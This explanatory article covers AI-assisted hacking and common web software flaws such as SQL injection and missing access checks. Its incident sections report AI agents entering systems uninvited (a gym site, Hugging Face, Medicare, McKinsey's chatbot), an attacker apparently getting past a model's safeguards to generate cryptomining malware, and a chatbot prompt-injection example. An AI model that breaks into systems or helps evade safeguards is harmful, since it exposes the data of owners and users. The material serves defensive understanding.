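# AI-assisted hacking and the weaknesses of ordinary software

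## How web software works, and what counts as a flaw

AI-assisted hacking is the use of AI models to find weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them to break in or disable the systems. People hacked by hand for decades before language models existed, and the targets are still mostly websites, company networks, and the business software behind them. Much of that software has ordinary defects. For example, a form may accept whatever a visitor types, a page may show one customer's records to another, or an administrator may never have changed the default password.

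If AI-assisted attackers mostly get in through such defects, better-built software would stop most of the attacks, however capable the models become. If they instead get in through flaws that no competent programmer could have foreseen, better-built software will help less, and the case for controlling the models themselves gets stronger. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what words mean, and both parts are easier to follow with an understanding of how a website handles a single visit.

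### One request, there and back

A static website sends every visitor the same stored files, while a dynamic site builds each page on demand, which leaves much more room for mistakes. MDN's *Client-server overview*, a guide for people learning web programming, gives the example of an invented dynamic site where a sports coach enters a team name and a number of players and gets back a suggested line-up.

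The coach's browser puts the team name and the number into a request and sends it to the web server, the program that answers connections from the internet. The web server compares the requested address with the rules in its configuration. If the page needs to be built, the server passes the request to the web application, which is the code that the site's own programmers wrote. The application reads the team name and the number from the request. It may also identify the coach from a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends with each request. It then fetches the players from the database, fills in a page template with them, and sends the finished page back through the web server with a status code: 200 for success, 404 if there is no such team, or 403 if this user may not see the page. Finally, the browser requests the style sheets and scripts, which the web server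 sends straight from its disk.

At several points on this route the programmers had to decide how far to trust what arrives.

The earliest is the request. The coach saw a form with two boxes, but the server receives only the request, and anyone can write one without using the form. MDN warns that users can change the values in a web address and send them again. A menu that offers squads of up to eleven players therefore doesn't stop a visitor from asking for a million. The application itself needs to check what kind of value it has received and how much work that value will cause.

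A login cookie carries a key that the server uses to look up whether someone has logged in and what that person may do. A valid key identifies the user, but a programmer still has to write the check for whether, for example, a coach may see a particular team. Such checks are called access control.

The application then communicates with the database, usually through a different protocol from the one the browser uses, as Aalto University's *Server-Side Functionality with a Database* explains. Text that a stranger typed therefore has to be put into a query written in another language. If the application does this carelessly, the database may treat part of the text as an instruction, a defect called injection. The database cannot easily catch this, because the query comes from the application, which has permission to send queries.

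Programmers easily forget that data from their own database can still be unsafe to put in a web page. A player's name stored there was typed by a person, perhaps months earlier, and somebody else's browser will interpret the page that includes it.

The web server's configuration also affects security, although it contains none of the application's code. One wrong rule can let anyone download a private file.

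### The words

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in software or its setup that lets someone do something the owner did not intend to allow. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw. A patch is the software maker's fix, and it offers no protection until the people who run the software install it.

The CVE Program keeps the public list of individual vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) formally define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on "confidentiality, integrity, or availability", meaning secrecy, correctness and whether the software works at all. On the coaches' site, a rival club might read the line-up before the match, alter it, or make the site unreachable on Saturday morning.

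Borderline cases take some judgement. Under the same rules, flooding a site with traffic does not by itself reveal a vulnerability, but a product that lacks the common defences against flooding may have one. Insecure default settings should generally count as vulnerabilities, but a well-documented setting that an authorised user chose to change should not, even if the change leaves the system unprotected.

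Two lists with similar names, CVE and CWE, come up often. CVE, which dates from 1999 according to the *History* published by MITRE, an American research organisation, lists individual vulnerabilities. CWE, which MITRE created in 2006, lists types of weakness. MITRE's *New to CWE* gives the example of a hard-coded password, in which a programmer writes a password into the source code and the administrators who later run the product cannot change it. That type has one entry, CWE-798, but any number of companies can make the same mistake independently, and each resulting vulnerability can get its own CVE number.

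The CVE list of individual vulnerabilities is far longer than the CWE list of weakness types. Vectra AI's *CVE explained*, a security vendor's guide, puts the number of CVE entries since 1999 at over 308,000, with 48,185 of them new in 2025. MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) reports that the October 2026 edition of CWE has 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new. That averages more than 300 vulnerabilities per type, though the figure is crude because one vulnerability can belong to several types. Even 16 overstates how often people discover new types of weakness. One of the new entries describes chip designs that behave differently in simulation than in the built circuit, and MITRE presents it as filling a gap in the list's coverage.

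"Zero-day" is the term most likely to mislead. NIST's *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute, defines it as an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability. VITA's *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from the state of Virginia's IT glossary, also includes vulnerabilities that people know about but cannot yet fix. The most useful definition of a zero-day is a vulnerability that someone attacks before the software's maker has issued a patch. The attack may be simple, and the mistake behind it may be a common one.

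Zero-day status is temporary. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and its partners reported that 11 of the 15 most routinely exploited vulnerabilities of 2023 began as zero-days, compared with two in the previous year's report. All 15 were publicly known by the time the list came out.

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the code and tooling around the model "scaffolding". It expects an attacker's scaffolding to be a better sign of how dangerous they are than the techniques they ask for.

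### Four kinds of weakness

For judging what AI-assisted attackers do, it helps to sort weaknesses by how much anyone knew beforehand. The coaches' site can supply the examples.

- Setup mistake. The club installs the site and leaves the administrator's password as printed in the manual. The code may be perfect. Reading the manual to the end would have prevented the problem.
- Published flaw. The site relies on a component whose maker announced a vulnerability and a patch in the spring, and by autumn the club has still not installed it. The remedy existed and the club didn't apply it.
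- Unpublished flaw of a familiar kind. The club's own programmer forgot to check that a coach who asks for a line-up belongs to that team. Nobody has reported this, so there is no patch to install. But the mistake is a standard one, and someone who went looking for it would have had a fair chance of finding it.
- Flaw of a new kind. The club was among the first to add a chatbot, and a sentence that a player wrote in a profile turns out to change the instructions the chatbot follows. At that time nobody had described the type. The club could have limited what the chatbot was able to reach, but it could hardly have tested for the mistake by name.

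CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, a list of flaws that attackers have used. One entry, CVE-2025-25257, is a flaw in Fortinet's FortiWeb, a product that companies buy to protect their web applications. The catalog classifies it as CWE-89, or SQL injection, which means injection into a database query.

A flaw moves from one of these groups to another on the day someone publishes it, and a new kind of flaw becomes familiar once people have seen enough of it. MITRE (2024) gave the chatbot mistake its own entry, CWE-1427, so a club that makes it today is making a known kind of mistake. A fair classification has to go by what people knew at the time of the attack.

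Leaving a default password in place is a setup mistake by the club, but under the CVE rules the password may also be a vulnerability in the product, since the maker chose it.

The CVE Program advises against assigning CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. A missing check in software that a company wrote for internal use will therefore normally not appear on the public CVE list, however elementary the flaw or serious the damage, so statistics based on CVE numbers will tend to undercount familiar kinds of flaws in such software.

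### What "novel" can mean

If an AI agent finds an unreported injection flaw in one company's website, a newspaper could truthfully write either that AI had discovered a previously unknown vulnerability or that it had used a trick from the 1990s. If an attacker uses the flaw before the company fixes it, the flaw is also a zero-day.

In August 2026 attackers used a flaw in Metabase, a program that companies use to query and chart their own data. Black Kite (2026), a firm that tracks security risks at suppliers, classed it as a maximum-severity flaw and a zero-day, which means attackers had exploited it before it was disclosed. Victims included the laptop maker Framework. The flaw was new to Metabase's customers, who had no patch to install. But it was a SQL injection, a type that had been in textbooks for years, so Metabase's programmers had a much better chance of avoiding it.

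Many of the flaw types that attackers use are old. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that cross-site scripting (getting a site to pass hostile code to another visitor's browser) and SQL injection led MITRE's 2025 ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses, with missing authorization in fourth place. In Borepatch's *The 2025 most dangerous software exploits list* (2026), a security blogger recalls demonstrating the fourth entry to a class in 1994 and calls all of the top four very old. That is one practitioner's memory, but Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) offers broader support. It reports that, according to a review CISA published in August, 41.5% of the entries in the agency's catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have been in MITRE's ranking nearly every year since 2019. The remaining entries may also belong to old types,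 since a type can be decades old without making the ranking that often.

Whether a flaw counts as a new type also depends on how narrowly the types are defined. The chatbot mistake has its own CWE entry, but it also involves a program wrongly treating input as instructions, so it is a form of injection. New types appear regularly in a list of 956 but almost never in a list of a dozen broad ones. MITRE quotes CWE's co-founder, Steve Christey Coley, as saying that every new language, framework or technology brings new weaknesses. Weaknesses can also appear in code that nobody has changed. The CVE rules give the example of encryption methods that became insecure because computers got faster.

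Whether AI exploits "basic" weaknesses depends on how "basic" is defined. Default passwords and unpatched published flaws are clearly basic, and flaws of a new kind clearly are not. Most of the disagreement is about unpublished flaws of familiar kinds. These are basic if judged by type, but many are not if the test is whether the victim could have known about them.

### Two versions of the claim

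The strong form of the claim is that AI misuse succeeds only because software is badly built. *Stop saying AI hacked the system* (Caruana, 2026) comes close to this. The column discusses three incidents from the summer and autumn of 2026 in which AI agents got into systems uninvited: a gym's booking site, the AI company Hugging Face, and Australia's Medicare. Caruana argues that the AI broke nothing and merely "found an unlocked side window", and that the system owners are responsible for the vulnerabilities.

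But Caruana also describes the vulnerability in each case as previously undiscovered. A householder can check the windows, but it is much less clear what the gym should have checked, particularly if it bought its booking software from another company. Caruana also blames inadequate security testing for the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos models found in open-source software after two decades. That may be right, but if every flaw anyone finds counts as evidence that software was badly built, the strong claim is true by definition and applies equally to hacking by humans.

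The term "badly built" is useful only if it means that the makers could reasonably have avoided the mistake. In 2007 MITRE proposed a usable standard, the "unforgivable" vulnerability, which Help Net Security summarises as a well-documented mistake with an obvious path of attack and a trivial exploit. CISA reckons that three of today's ten most common types of vulnerability would have qualified then. Under a standard like that, a few well-attested AI break-ins through flaws that careful makers had missed would disprove the strong claim, because it contains the word "only".

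The weak form of the claim is that most AI-assisted attacks so far have used familiar weaknesses. This can be checked by counting attacks, and it allows exceptions. It also needs a comparison with attackers who don't use AI, because they mostly use familiar weaknesses too. Help Net Security reports CISA's finding that most compromises in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known vulnerabilities. CISA's own announcement, reprinted in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, is slightly more cautious and attributes this to "many" attackers. It also describes the review as a baseline from before AI-enabled discovery of vulnerabilities becomes more widespread, so even if the weak claim is right about those years, it could be wrong about the next two.

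The weak claim also gives little support to the strong one. Criminals use default passwords because they work, but a count of past break-ins cannot show how criminals would fare if every owner changed those passwords. Tests of AI agents against carefully maintained software come closer to showing this.

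## Input that is not checked

The flaws in FortiWeb and Metabase were both SQL injections, the clearest case of a mistake programmers make in many other places. A program combines text from outside with its own instructions and passes the result to an interpreter, meaning any software that reads text and acts on it. The interpreter receives a single piece of text, with nothing to show which words came from the programmer and which came from outside. MITRE's *CWE-74*, the general entry for injection, covers SQL injection, cross-site scripting and operating-system command injection.

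### A player called O'Brien

Suppose the coaches' site lets a coach search for players by surname. The programmer writes the fixed part of a query in SQL, the language most such databases use, to find every player whose surname equals a piece of quoted text. SQL marks both the start and end of quoted text with an apostrophe. The application puts whatever the coach typed between two apostrophes and sends the whole query to the database.

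This works for Smith. With O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe after the O as the closing quotation mark, so the surname in the request becomes O. The database then tries to read the remaining "Brien" and stray apostrophe as more SQL. They aren't valid SQL, so it returns an error and the coach can't find the player.

The coach did nothing wrong and still changed the structure of the query. Somebody who knows SQL could put valid SQL after the apostrophe, and the database would run it with all the application's permissions. According to MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for SQL injection, an attacker may be able to read or delete other people's data, or log in as another user without knowing the password. MITRE attributes the problem to SQL itself, which makes no real distinction between commands and data. In 2008, attackers compromised a large number of web servers with a single piece of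 text that worked against many different programs.

The first public description of SQL injection appeared in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), an article in the Christmas Day issue of the hacker magazine Phrack. eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013) identifies the writer as Jeff Forristal, who by then was chief technology officer of a security company.

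### Sending the instruction and the data separately

A parameterised query removes the ambiguity. The application first gives the database a query with a placeholder for the surname, and the database works out the query's structure. The application passes the surname separately, as a value to compare. Because the structure is already fixed, the database treats an apostrophe as part of the surname, and a search for O'Brien works correctly.

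OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from the foundation behind the OWASP Top 10 list of web risks, recommends parameterised queries as the first choice. They let the database distinguish code from data whatever a user types. OWASP also considers them easier to understand than queries pasted together from strings, so the safe method takes the programmer no extra effort.

A placeholder can stand for a value, but not for the name of a table or column, or for the direction of a sort. If the coach can choose whether to sort the squad by age or by goals scored, the program has to put a column name in the query itself. OWASP advises looking up the coach's choice in a short list of permitted names written into the code, so that the coach's text never reaches the query. This limit on placeholders was the weak point in McKinsey's chatbot in 2026.

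### The same mistake with other interpreters

In cross-site scripting, the interpreter is a visitor's browser. A web page mixes text for display with markup and scripts, and the browser uses characters such as angle brackets to tell which is which. If the coaches' site inserts a player's stored name unchanged, a script hidden in the name runs in the browser of every coach who views the squad and can do whatever the site allows that coach to do. The usual defence is output encoding, in which the application replaces each special character with a code just before inserting the name. The browser displays each code as the original character and does not treat it as markup.

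Websites sometimes use other programs on the same server for tasks such as shrinking uploaded photographs. A quick way to run such a program is to build a line of text, like one an administrator would type, and pass it to the shell, the operating system's command interpreter. If that line includes an unchecked file name chosen by a visitor, the visitor can use the shell's special characters to end the intended command and begin another. MITRE suggests avoiding the shell and using the programming language's own functions instead. Nadeau, in *CISA and FBI warn the public about OS command injection vulnerabilities*, reports that the two agencies issued an alert in July 2024 about these flaws, which are preventable but still common. A related flaw, code injection, occurs when a program runs outside text as code in a programming language.

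A file path lists the folders that lead to a file, and it can include a step up to the enclosing folder. Suppose the club's site serves documents by adding the name in the request to the path of its documents folder. A visitor can then put upward steps in the name to leave that folder and reach other files, such as one that holds the database password. This flaw is called path traversal. A safer design gives each document a number and has the server look up the matching file, so a request returns either a numbered document or an error.

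Unsafe deserialisation can also let a stranger's data control what a program does, even though no text is pasted into a query. Programs hold data as connected objects, which they have to flatten into a sequence of bytes before sending it over a network. The receiving program then rebuilds the objects, a step called deserialisation. With a simple format, it can only recover plain values such as numbers and text. Richer formats let the incoming data specify what kinds of object to build, or refer to parts of the receiving program, and rebuilding these objects can run code before the application has looked at the result. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, compares this to a mailroom that opens every package and follows any instructions inside.

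Unchecked lengths cause a similar problem in memory. In languages such as C, the programmer reserves a fixed stretch of memory, and the language does not check whether the incoming data fits. If the program reserves 20 bytes for a surname and copies in 200, the other 180 overwrite whatever comes next. That may be another player's name, or it may be the address of the next instruction to run, in which case whoever wrote the long surname can influence what the computer does. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and FBI Warn Against Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* lists corrupted data, crashes and unauthorised code execution as possible results. The warning itself, from CISA (2025) and the FBI, treats these overflows as a class of flaw that manufacturers can eliminate at the design stage. One recommended way is to use memory-safe languages, which check lengths automatically.

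### Why filtering out bad characters fails

People often use "checking the input" to mean any of three defences. Validation tests whether a value makes sense for its purpose, for example whether a squad size is a whole number between one and eleven. Output encoding accepts the value but changes how the program writes it for a particular interpreter. Parameterisation keeps the value out of the instruction.

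Validation cannot stop SQL injection on its own, because a surname field has to accept some of the characters that can be used for injection. MITRE gives the example of O'Reilly, a valid surname that would be stored incorrectly if the apostrophe were removed. Double-barrelled surnames need hyphens, but in SQL two hyphens in a row start a comment, which the database ignores.

A simple but unreliable defense is a denylist, a list of dangerous characters or words that the program removes or rejects. MITRE calls this approach "riddled with loopholes". The programmer would have to foresee every way in which an interpreter might read the text. For example, removing apostrophes does not protect a query where the input is used as a number, because numbers normally have no quotation marks for an attacker to break out of. The same text may also be sent later to a web page or a shell, each with its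 own special characters.

Even a strict list of permitted characters can fail in this way. MITRE describes a program that lists the contents of a folder and accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in the folder's name. This blocks the characters that would start a second command or reach another folder. But a name that begins with a hyphen passes the check, and the listing tool treats it as an option that changes what the tool does. The programmer considered the shell and file paths but forgot the tool's own rules for reading input. Keeping the value separate from the instruction leaves the programmer much less to foresee.

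The sources disagree somewhat about escaping, the database version of encoding. In escaping, the program marks each special character so that the database reads it literally. OWASP puts escaping all user input last among its four main options and labels it "strongly discouraged", because the details depend on the database and nobody can guarantee that it works everywhere. MITRE ranks proper encoding, escaping and quoting above input validation, but warns that manual escaping will not make an application secure. It also says that parameterised statements can offer stronger guarantees than input checks, which brings its position closer to OWASP's. A web page mixes text and markup by design, so there is less choice and encoding has to be the main defence.

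Validation is still useful for stopping nonsense, such as a squad of a million, and sometimes it is the best defence available. A chatbot receives its instructions and the user's text together, and language models have no reliable equivalent of a placeholder. MITRE gives the example of an application that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, where a user could add further instructions after the second number. MITRE suggests accepting only input in the form of a CWE number. This works because CWE numbers have a narrow format, but it would not help a chatbot that summarises emails.

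### How common these weaknesses are

Cross-site scripting and SQL injection lead MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), the latest edition of the ranking. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) had no announcement of a 2026 edition as of October 28.

"Most dangerous" has a specific meaning here. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains that the ranking draws on 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. For each type of weakness, MITRE counts the vulnerabilities and averages their severity on CVSS, a standard scale that runs up to 10. It then rescales both figures against the lowest and highest values in the data, and multiplies them:

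- frequency = (count − lowest count) ÷ (highest count − lowest count)
- severity = (average CVSS − lowest CVSS) ÷ (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)
- score = frequency × severity × 100

A type of weakness with a frequency of 0.5 and a severity of 0.6 scores 30, while one with the highest possible severity but a frequency of 0.02 scores only 2. MITRE intends this because, in its view, a mistake developers rarely make doesn't belong on the list. As a result, the ranking mostly reflects what people find and report, which may differ from what attackers use.

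MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* provides a partial check by applying the same scoring to 182 flaws from CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The resulting order is considerably different.

| Weakness | Rank among reported flaws | Rank among exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 |
| SQL injection | 2 | outside the top 10 |
| Out-of-bounds write (writing past the end of reserved memory) | 5 | 3 |
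| Path traversal | 6 | 6 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 1 |
| Code injection | 10 | 7 |
| Classic buffer overflow (copying without checking the size) | 11 | outside the top 10 |
| Stack-based buffer overflow | 14 | outside the top 10 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 15 | 5 |
| Heap-based buffer overflow | 16 | 9 |
| Improper input validation (the general entry) | 18 | outside the top 10 |

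This table includes seven of the top ten types of exploited flaw. Two of the other three are failures to check who is making a request, and the third is a different kind of memory error.

MITRE suggests that the two rankings may differ partly because scanning tools find some types of flaw more easily than others. Attackers may also prefer flaws that let them run code, which would help explain why command injection comes first. And some attacks are harder for defenders to notice, so the catalogue may undercount them.

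The year-on-year changes also need careful interpretation. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), cross-site scripting records rose by more than 3,000 and SQL injection records by almost 1,000, but the total number of CVE records also grew. The three buffer overflow entries are new to the list only because MITRE stopped grouping specific weakness types into a simplified set of 130.

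SQL injection's absence from the exploited top ten is not very reassuring, because both rankings count each flaw once, however many victims it has. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product from Progress, to attack its users. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) puts the toll at 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, based on figures from the security company Emsisoft. The *Secure by Design Alert*, which CISA and the FBI wrote in response to an SQL injection in a file-transfer product, criticises manufacturers for still shipping this defect after two decades of documentation and effective remedies.

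### React2Shell

React is a widely used library for building web pages. Recent versions run partly on the server and let a browser call functions there. React encodes the call as a web request in the browser and decodes it on the server. On December 3, 2025, React (2025) disclosed a flaw in this decoding step, an unsafe deserialisation, that let anyone run code on the server without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, got the maximum severity score of 10.0 and soon became known as React2Shell. A site that supported React's server components could be vulnerable even if its programmers had never written a function for browsers to call.

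Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, reported the flaw on November 29 through Meta's reward programme for such reports. Meta's researchers confirmed it the next day, a fix existed by December 1, and the React team released it with the announcement on December 3.

Site owners had little time to install the patch. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, reports that working exploit code began circulating about 30 hours after disclosure. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on December 5, according to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). Next.js, a popular framework, includes its own copy of React, so many tools that check a site's components did not flag Next.js as affected. Davidson also warns about fake exploits that worked only on sites whose programmers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions. An owner who tested a vulnerable site with one of these could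 wrongly conclude that it was safe.

The first example involving AI is from February 2026. *AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell* (Bill and Jones, 2026) describes an attack on a honeypot, a decoy system that the security company Darktrace, their employer, runs on the internet to observe attackers. The attacker got in through management software that Darktrace deliberately leaves open without a password, then loaded a script. The script looked for other servers with the React2Shell flaw and installed a program on them that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. Bill and Jones worked out from the mining service's public statistics that the attacker had infected 91 machines and earned about £5 in total.

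Bill and Jones infer from the script's style that a language model wrote it. The script had thorough comments, which malware writers usually leave out, and a line saying it was for education and research only. They take that line as a sign that the attacker used prompts to get past a model's safeguards. AI-text detectors also flagged parts of the script. This evidence is not conclusive, since people write comments too and such detectors make mistakes, but the inference is plausible.

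It is less clear how much the AI helped. Bill and Jones say a single session with a model was enough to produce the tool, but their evidence is the finished script, which doesn't show how many sessions it took. Working exploit code had been public since early December, and Rapid7 notes that Metasploit, a standard toolkit for security testing, had a module for the flaw. A person with modest skills could have assembled something similar without AI, though probably more slowly. The attack fits the weak form of the claim well. The attacker got into the decoy through a setup mistake and into the other machines through a published flaw. A patch for that flaw had been available for over two months when Darktrace reported the case.

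### McKinsey's chatbot

The McKinsey case involved a flaw that nobody had published. The consulting firm's staff use an internal chatbot called Lilli to search its research and discuss their work. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, describes how the start-up's AI agent found a way into Lilli on February 28, 2026.

The agent found more than 200 documented API endpoints for Lilli, 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches in the database. Its programmers had used placeholders for the values in each search, as textbooks advise, but placeholders cannot protect field names, which the application copied directly from the request into the SQL.

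CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and change the whole production database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that the model usage cost $20. By CodeWall's count, the exposed material included 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. The database also held the standing instructions that control how Lilli answers, so an attacker could have quietly altered the advice consultants received. CodeWall alerted McKinsey on March 1, McKinsey closed the unprotected entry points on March 2, and CodeWall published its account a week later.

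McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability to The Stack and said it had fixed the problem within hours. It added that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

The two companies agree about the flaw and the repair, but McKinsey has not endorsed the scale CodeWall reports. Both statements could be true, because CodeWall mostly counts what its agent could have reached, while McKinsey's statement concerns what somebody actually accessed. CodeWall also lists 728,000 files. SmarterX, citing the Financial Times, reports that a source close to McKinsey said only the file names were accessible and the files were stored elsewhere. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs,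 which limits what outsiders can verify.

CodeWall writes that the agent suggested McKinsey as a target by itself. But Price told The Stack that McKinsey was among the answers a model gave when Price asked for high-profile organisations with public policies on reporting vulnerabilities.

D'Angelo, who co-founded a company that tests AI applications, considers the incident an ordinary application-security failure that happened to reach an AI system. That seems right, since the type of flaw dates from 1998 and the chatbot's language model played no part in the break-in. But Price says that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers missed the flaw for more than two years, and that ZAP, a widely used free scanner, also missed it when CodeWall tried it. Price has a product to sell, and McKinsey has not commented publicly on that point. If Price is right, the programmers could have prevented the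 flaw by following OWASP's free advice about column names, but a security team that relied on standard scanners would probably never have found it.

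## Missing permission checks, default passwords and exposed keys

Strangers could reach the injection flaw in McKinsey's chatbot only because the entry point that contained it required no login. In many other break-ins, the attacker sends an ordinary request with no injection, and the software carries it out because nobody wrote a check on who may make it, or because whoever installed the software never switched the check on.

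### Who a user is, and what that user may do

Authentication establishes who a user is, usually with a password, and authorisation determines what that user may see or do. A site can authenticate users correctly but fail to check their permissions.

A site authenticates each user once, at login, and most programmers use ready-made frameworks for this. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), the current OWASP Top 10, suggests that these frameworks have made authentication failures less common. A site must check authorisation at every request, and the rules depend on the business, so the site's own programmers have to write them.

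Suppose the coaches' site charges each club a yearly fee and lets the club's treasurer download the invoices. A treasurer logs in and clicks invoice 1041. The browser sends that number with the login cookie. The server uses the cookie to confirm that the request comes from a logged-in customer, fetches the invoice from the database and sends it back.

The treasurer then changes 1041 to 1040 in the web address. The server again confirms that the request comes from a logged-in customer and sends back invoice 1040, which belongs to a rival club. The programmer wrote code to check that the user was a customer, but not that the invoice belonged to that customer.

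This type of flaw is called broken object-level authorisation. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes it as a failure to check whether a user has permission to access, modify or delete a particular object, such as an invoice. It ranks first on OWASP's separate list of risks for programming interfaces and is the fourth most reported type at HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws.

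The repair is often a single extra condition in the database query. The application searches for an invoice numbered 1040 that belongs to this treasurer's club, and finds nothing. A more thorough approach is to deny by default, so that every request fails unless a rule permits it. If a programmer forgets a rule, a customer is locked out and complains, which is much better than a silent leak. CPO Magazine lists the absence of this design among OWASP's examples of broken access control, along with identifiers that outsiders can guess. Long random invoice numbers would make guessing impractical, but anyone who got the address from a forwarded email could still open the invoice.

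### Why scanners miss these errors

An automatic scanner looking for injection sends unusual input and watches for a symptom, such as a database error. The request for invoice 1040 produces no symptom, because the server returns status code 200 and a correctly formatted invoice, exactly as it does for the rightful owner.

To recognise the mistake, a scanner needs information showing that invoice 1040 belongs to someone else. Testers can provide this by creating two accounts and trying to fetch one account's records while logged in as the other. The scanner also needs the rule that clubs may not read each other's invoices. This is harder to provide because the business decides who may see what, and similar access may be allowed elsewhere on the same site. Every club may read every other club's fixture list, an accountant may handle the invoices of three clubs, and the league's treasurer may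 see every club's invoices.

Tools that read source code have the same difficulty. They can recognise a query built by joining strings, because the dangerous construction is in the code, but a page that lacks a necessary ownership check looks the same to them as a page that doesn't need one. A person who reads the word "invoice" can guess that the page needs the check, and a language model often can too.

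### Mistakes in the setup

Setup mistakes are much easier to detect automatically, which helps owners and attackers alike.

Default passwords are the simplest case. Manufacturers often give every unit of a product the same password, so anyone who recognises the product can look it up. They can prevent this by giving each unit its own password or by requiring the owner to choose one before the product will start. Criminals have used weak and default passwords in AI-assisted campaigns. Limiting login attempts slows down password guessing.

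A key is a long secret string that a program sends to identify itself to another service, as a person sends a password. Programmers sometimes write a key into their code while testing and later publish the code. Deleting the key from the latest version doesn't help much because public code repositories usually keep earlier versions, so the owner has to cancel the key and issue a new one. Until then, the service can't distinguish a thief from the legitimate program. OpenAI's models used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts during the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.

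Administration pages let a system's owner change its settings, read its records and sometimes run commands. Developers often leave them without a password while they work, which is reasonable on a laptop that nobody else can reach. If the owner later moves the software to a public server with the same settings, anyone can open the page. O'Reilly's *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (2026) describes hundreds of such pages belonging to users of Clawdbot, an AI agent, later renamed OpenClaw, that people run on their own computers. Many owners had kept the development defaults. The pages exposed keys and conversation histories, and let visitors run commands on the owner's behalf. In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, O'Reilly advised treating an agent like any other service on the internet, with proper authentication and no public control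 page.

Programming interfaces, or APIs, are the entry points that programs use instead of web pages. Because visitors don't see them, a company may put a login screen in front of its website and forget to protect the API behind it. McKinsey required a login for most of its chatbot's entry points, so leaving the others open was probably an oversight.

### The OWASP Top 10 of 2025

OWASP ranks broken access control first and setup mistakes, which it calls security misconfiguration, second.

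| Rank in 2025 | Category | Rank in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken access control | 1 |
| 2 | Security misconfiguration | 5 |
| 3 | Software supply chain failures (outdated or compromised components, and the systems that build and deliver them) | 6, under a narrower definition |
| 4 | Cryptographic failures | 2 |
| 5 | Injection | 3 |
| 6 | Insecure design | 4 |
| 7 | Authentication failures | 7 |
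| 8 | Software or data integrity failures | 8 |
| 9 | Security logging and alerting failures | 9 |
| 10 | Mishandling of exceptional conditions | new |

A dozen named organisations and several anonymous ones gave OWASP test results for more than 2.8 million applications. Most of the named organisations sell security testing or testing tools. For each type of weakness, they reported how many applications they had tested in a given year, from 2021 onwards. They also reported how many of those applications had the weakness at least once, so an application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four.

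OWASP sorted 248 types of weakness into the ten categories, with at most 40 in each. It then combined how common the weaknesses were with how easy they are to exploit and how much damage they do, which it estimated from the severity scores of published CVE records. This is why broken access control ranks above cryptographic failures, even though OWASP gives it a figure of 3.73% and cryptographic failures 3.80%.

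The test data determined only eight of the ten categories. OWASP surveyed practitioners to choose the other two, and they voted for supply chain failures and for logging and alerting failures. OWASP used a survey because the data mostly reflect what automated tests can find, and testers may need years to develop reliable, large-scale checks for a new weakness.

The rankings also depend on how OWASP defines its categories. In 2021, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chooses, was a separate category, ranked tenth. OWASP has since merged it into broken access control.

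MITRE's ranking is quite different from OWASP's, with injection flaws at the top, because it counts published vulnerabilities. OWASP notes that injection has more CVE entries than any of its other categories. A missing ownership check in one company's website rarely becomes a CVE entry, but testing the site can reveal it.

### What 3.73% measures

OWASP writes that, on average, 3.73% of the applications tested had one or more of the 40 types of weakness in the access control category. Read literally, that is about one application in 27.

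OWASP probably took the percentage of applications with each type of weakness and averaged the 40 results, which fits the words "on average" better. The contributors reported each type separately, and the same application may appear in several totals, so those totals don't show how many applications had at least one of the 40. *Broken Access Control*, an unsigned web page that summarises the category, supports this interpretation because it gives a maximum rate of 20.15%. One type of weakness could hardly affect a fifth of applications if fewer than 4% had any of them.

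The share of applications with at least one of these flaws is much higher than 3.73%, the average for a single type. If the contributors had tested every application for all 40 types, the 40 percentages would add up to about 149% (40 × 3.73). The share with at least one flaw could then be as low as 20% if the flaws were concentrated in the same badly made applications, or could approach 100% if they were spread evenly.

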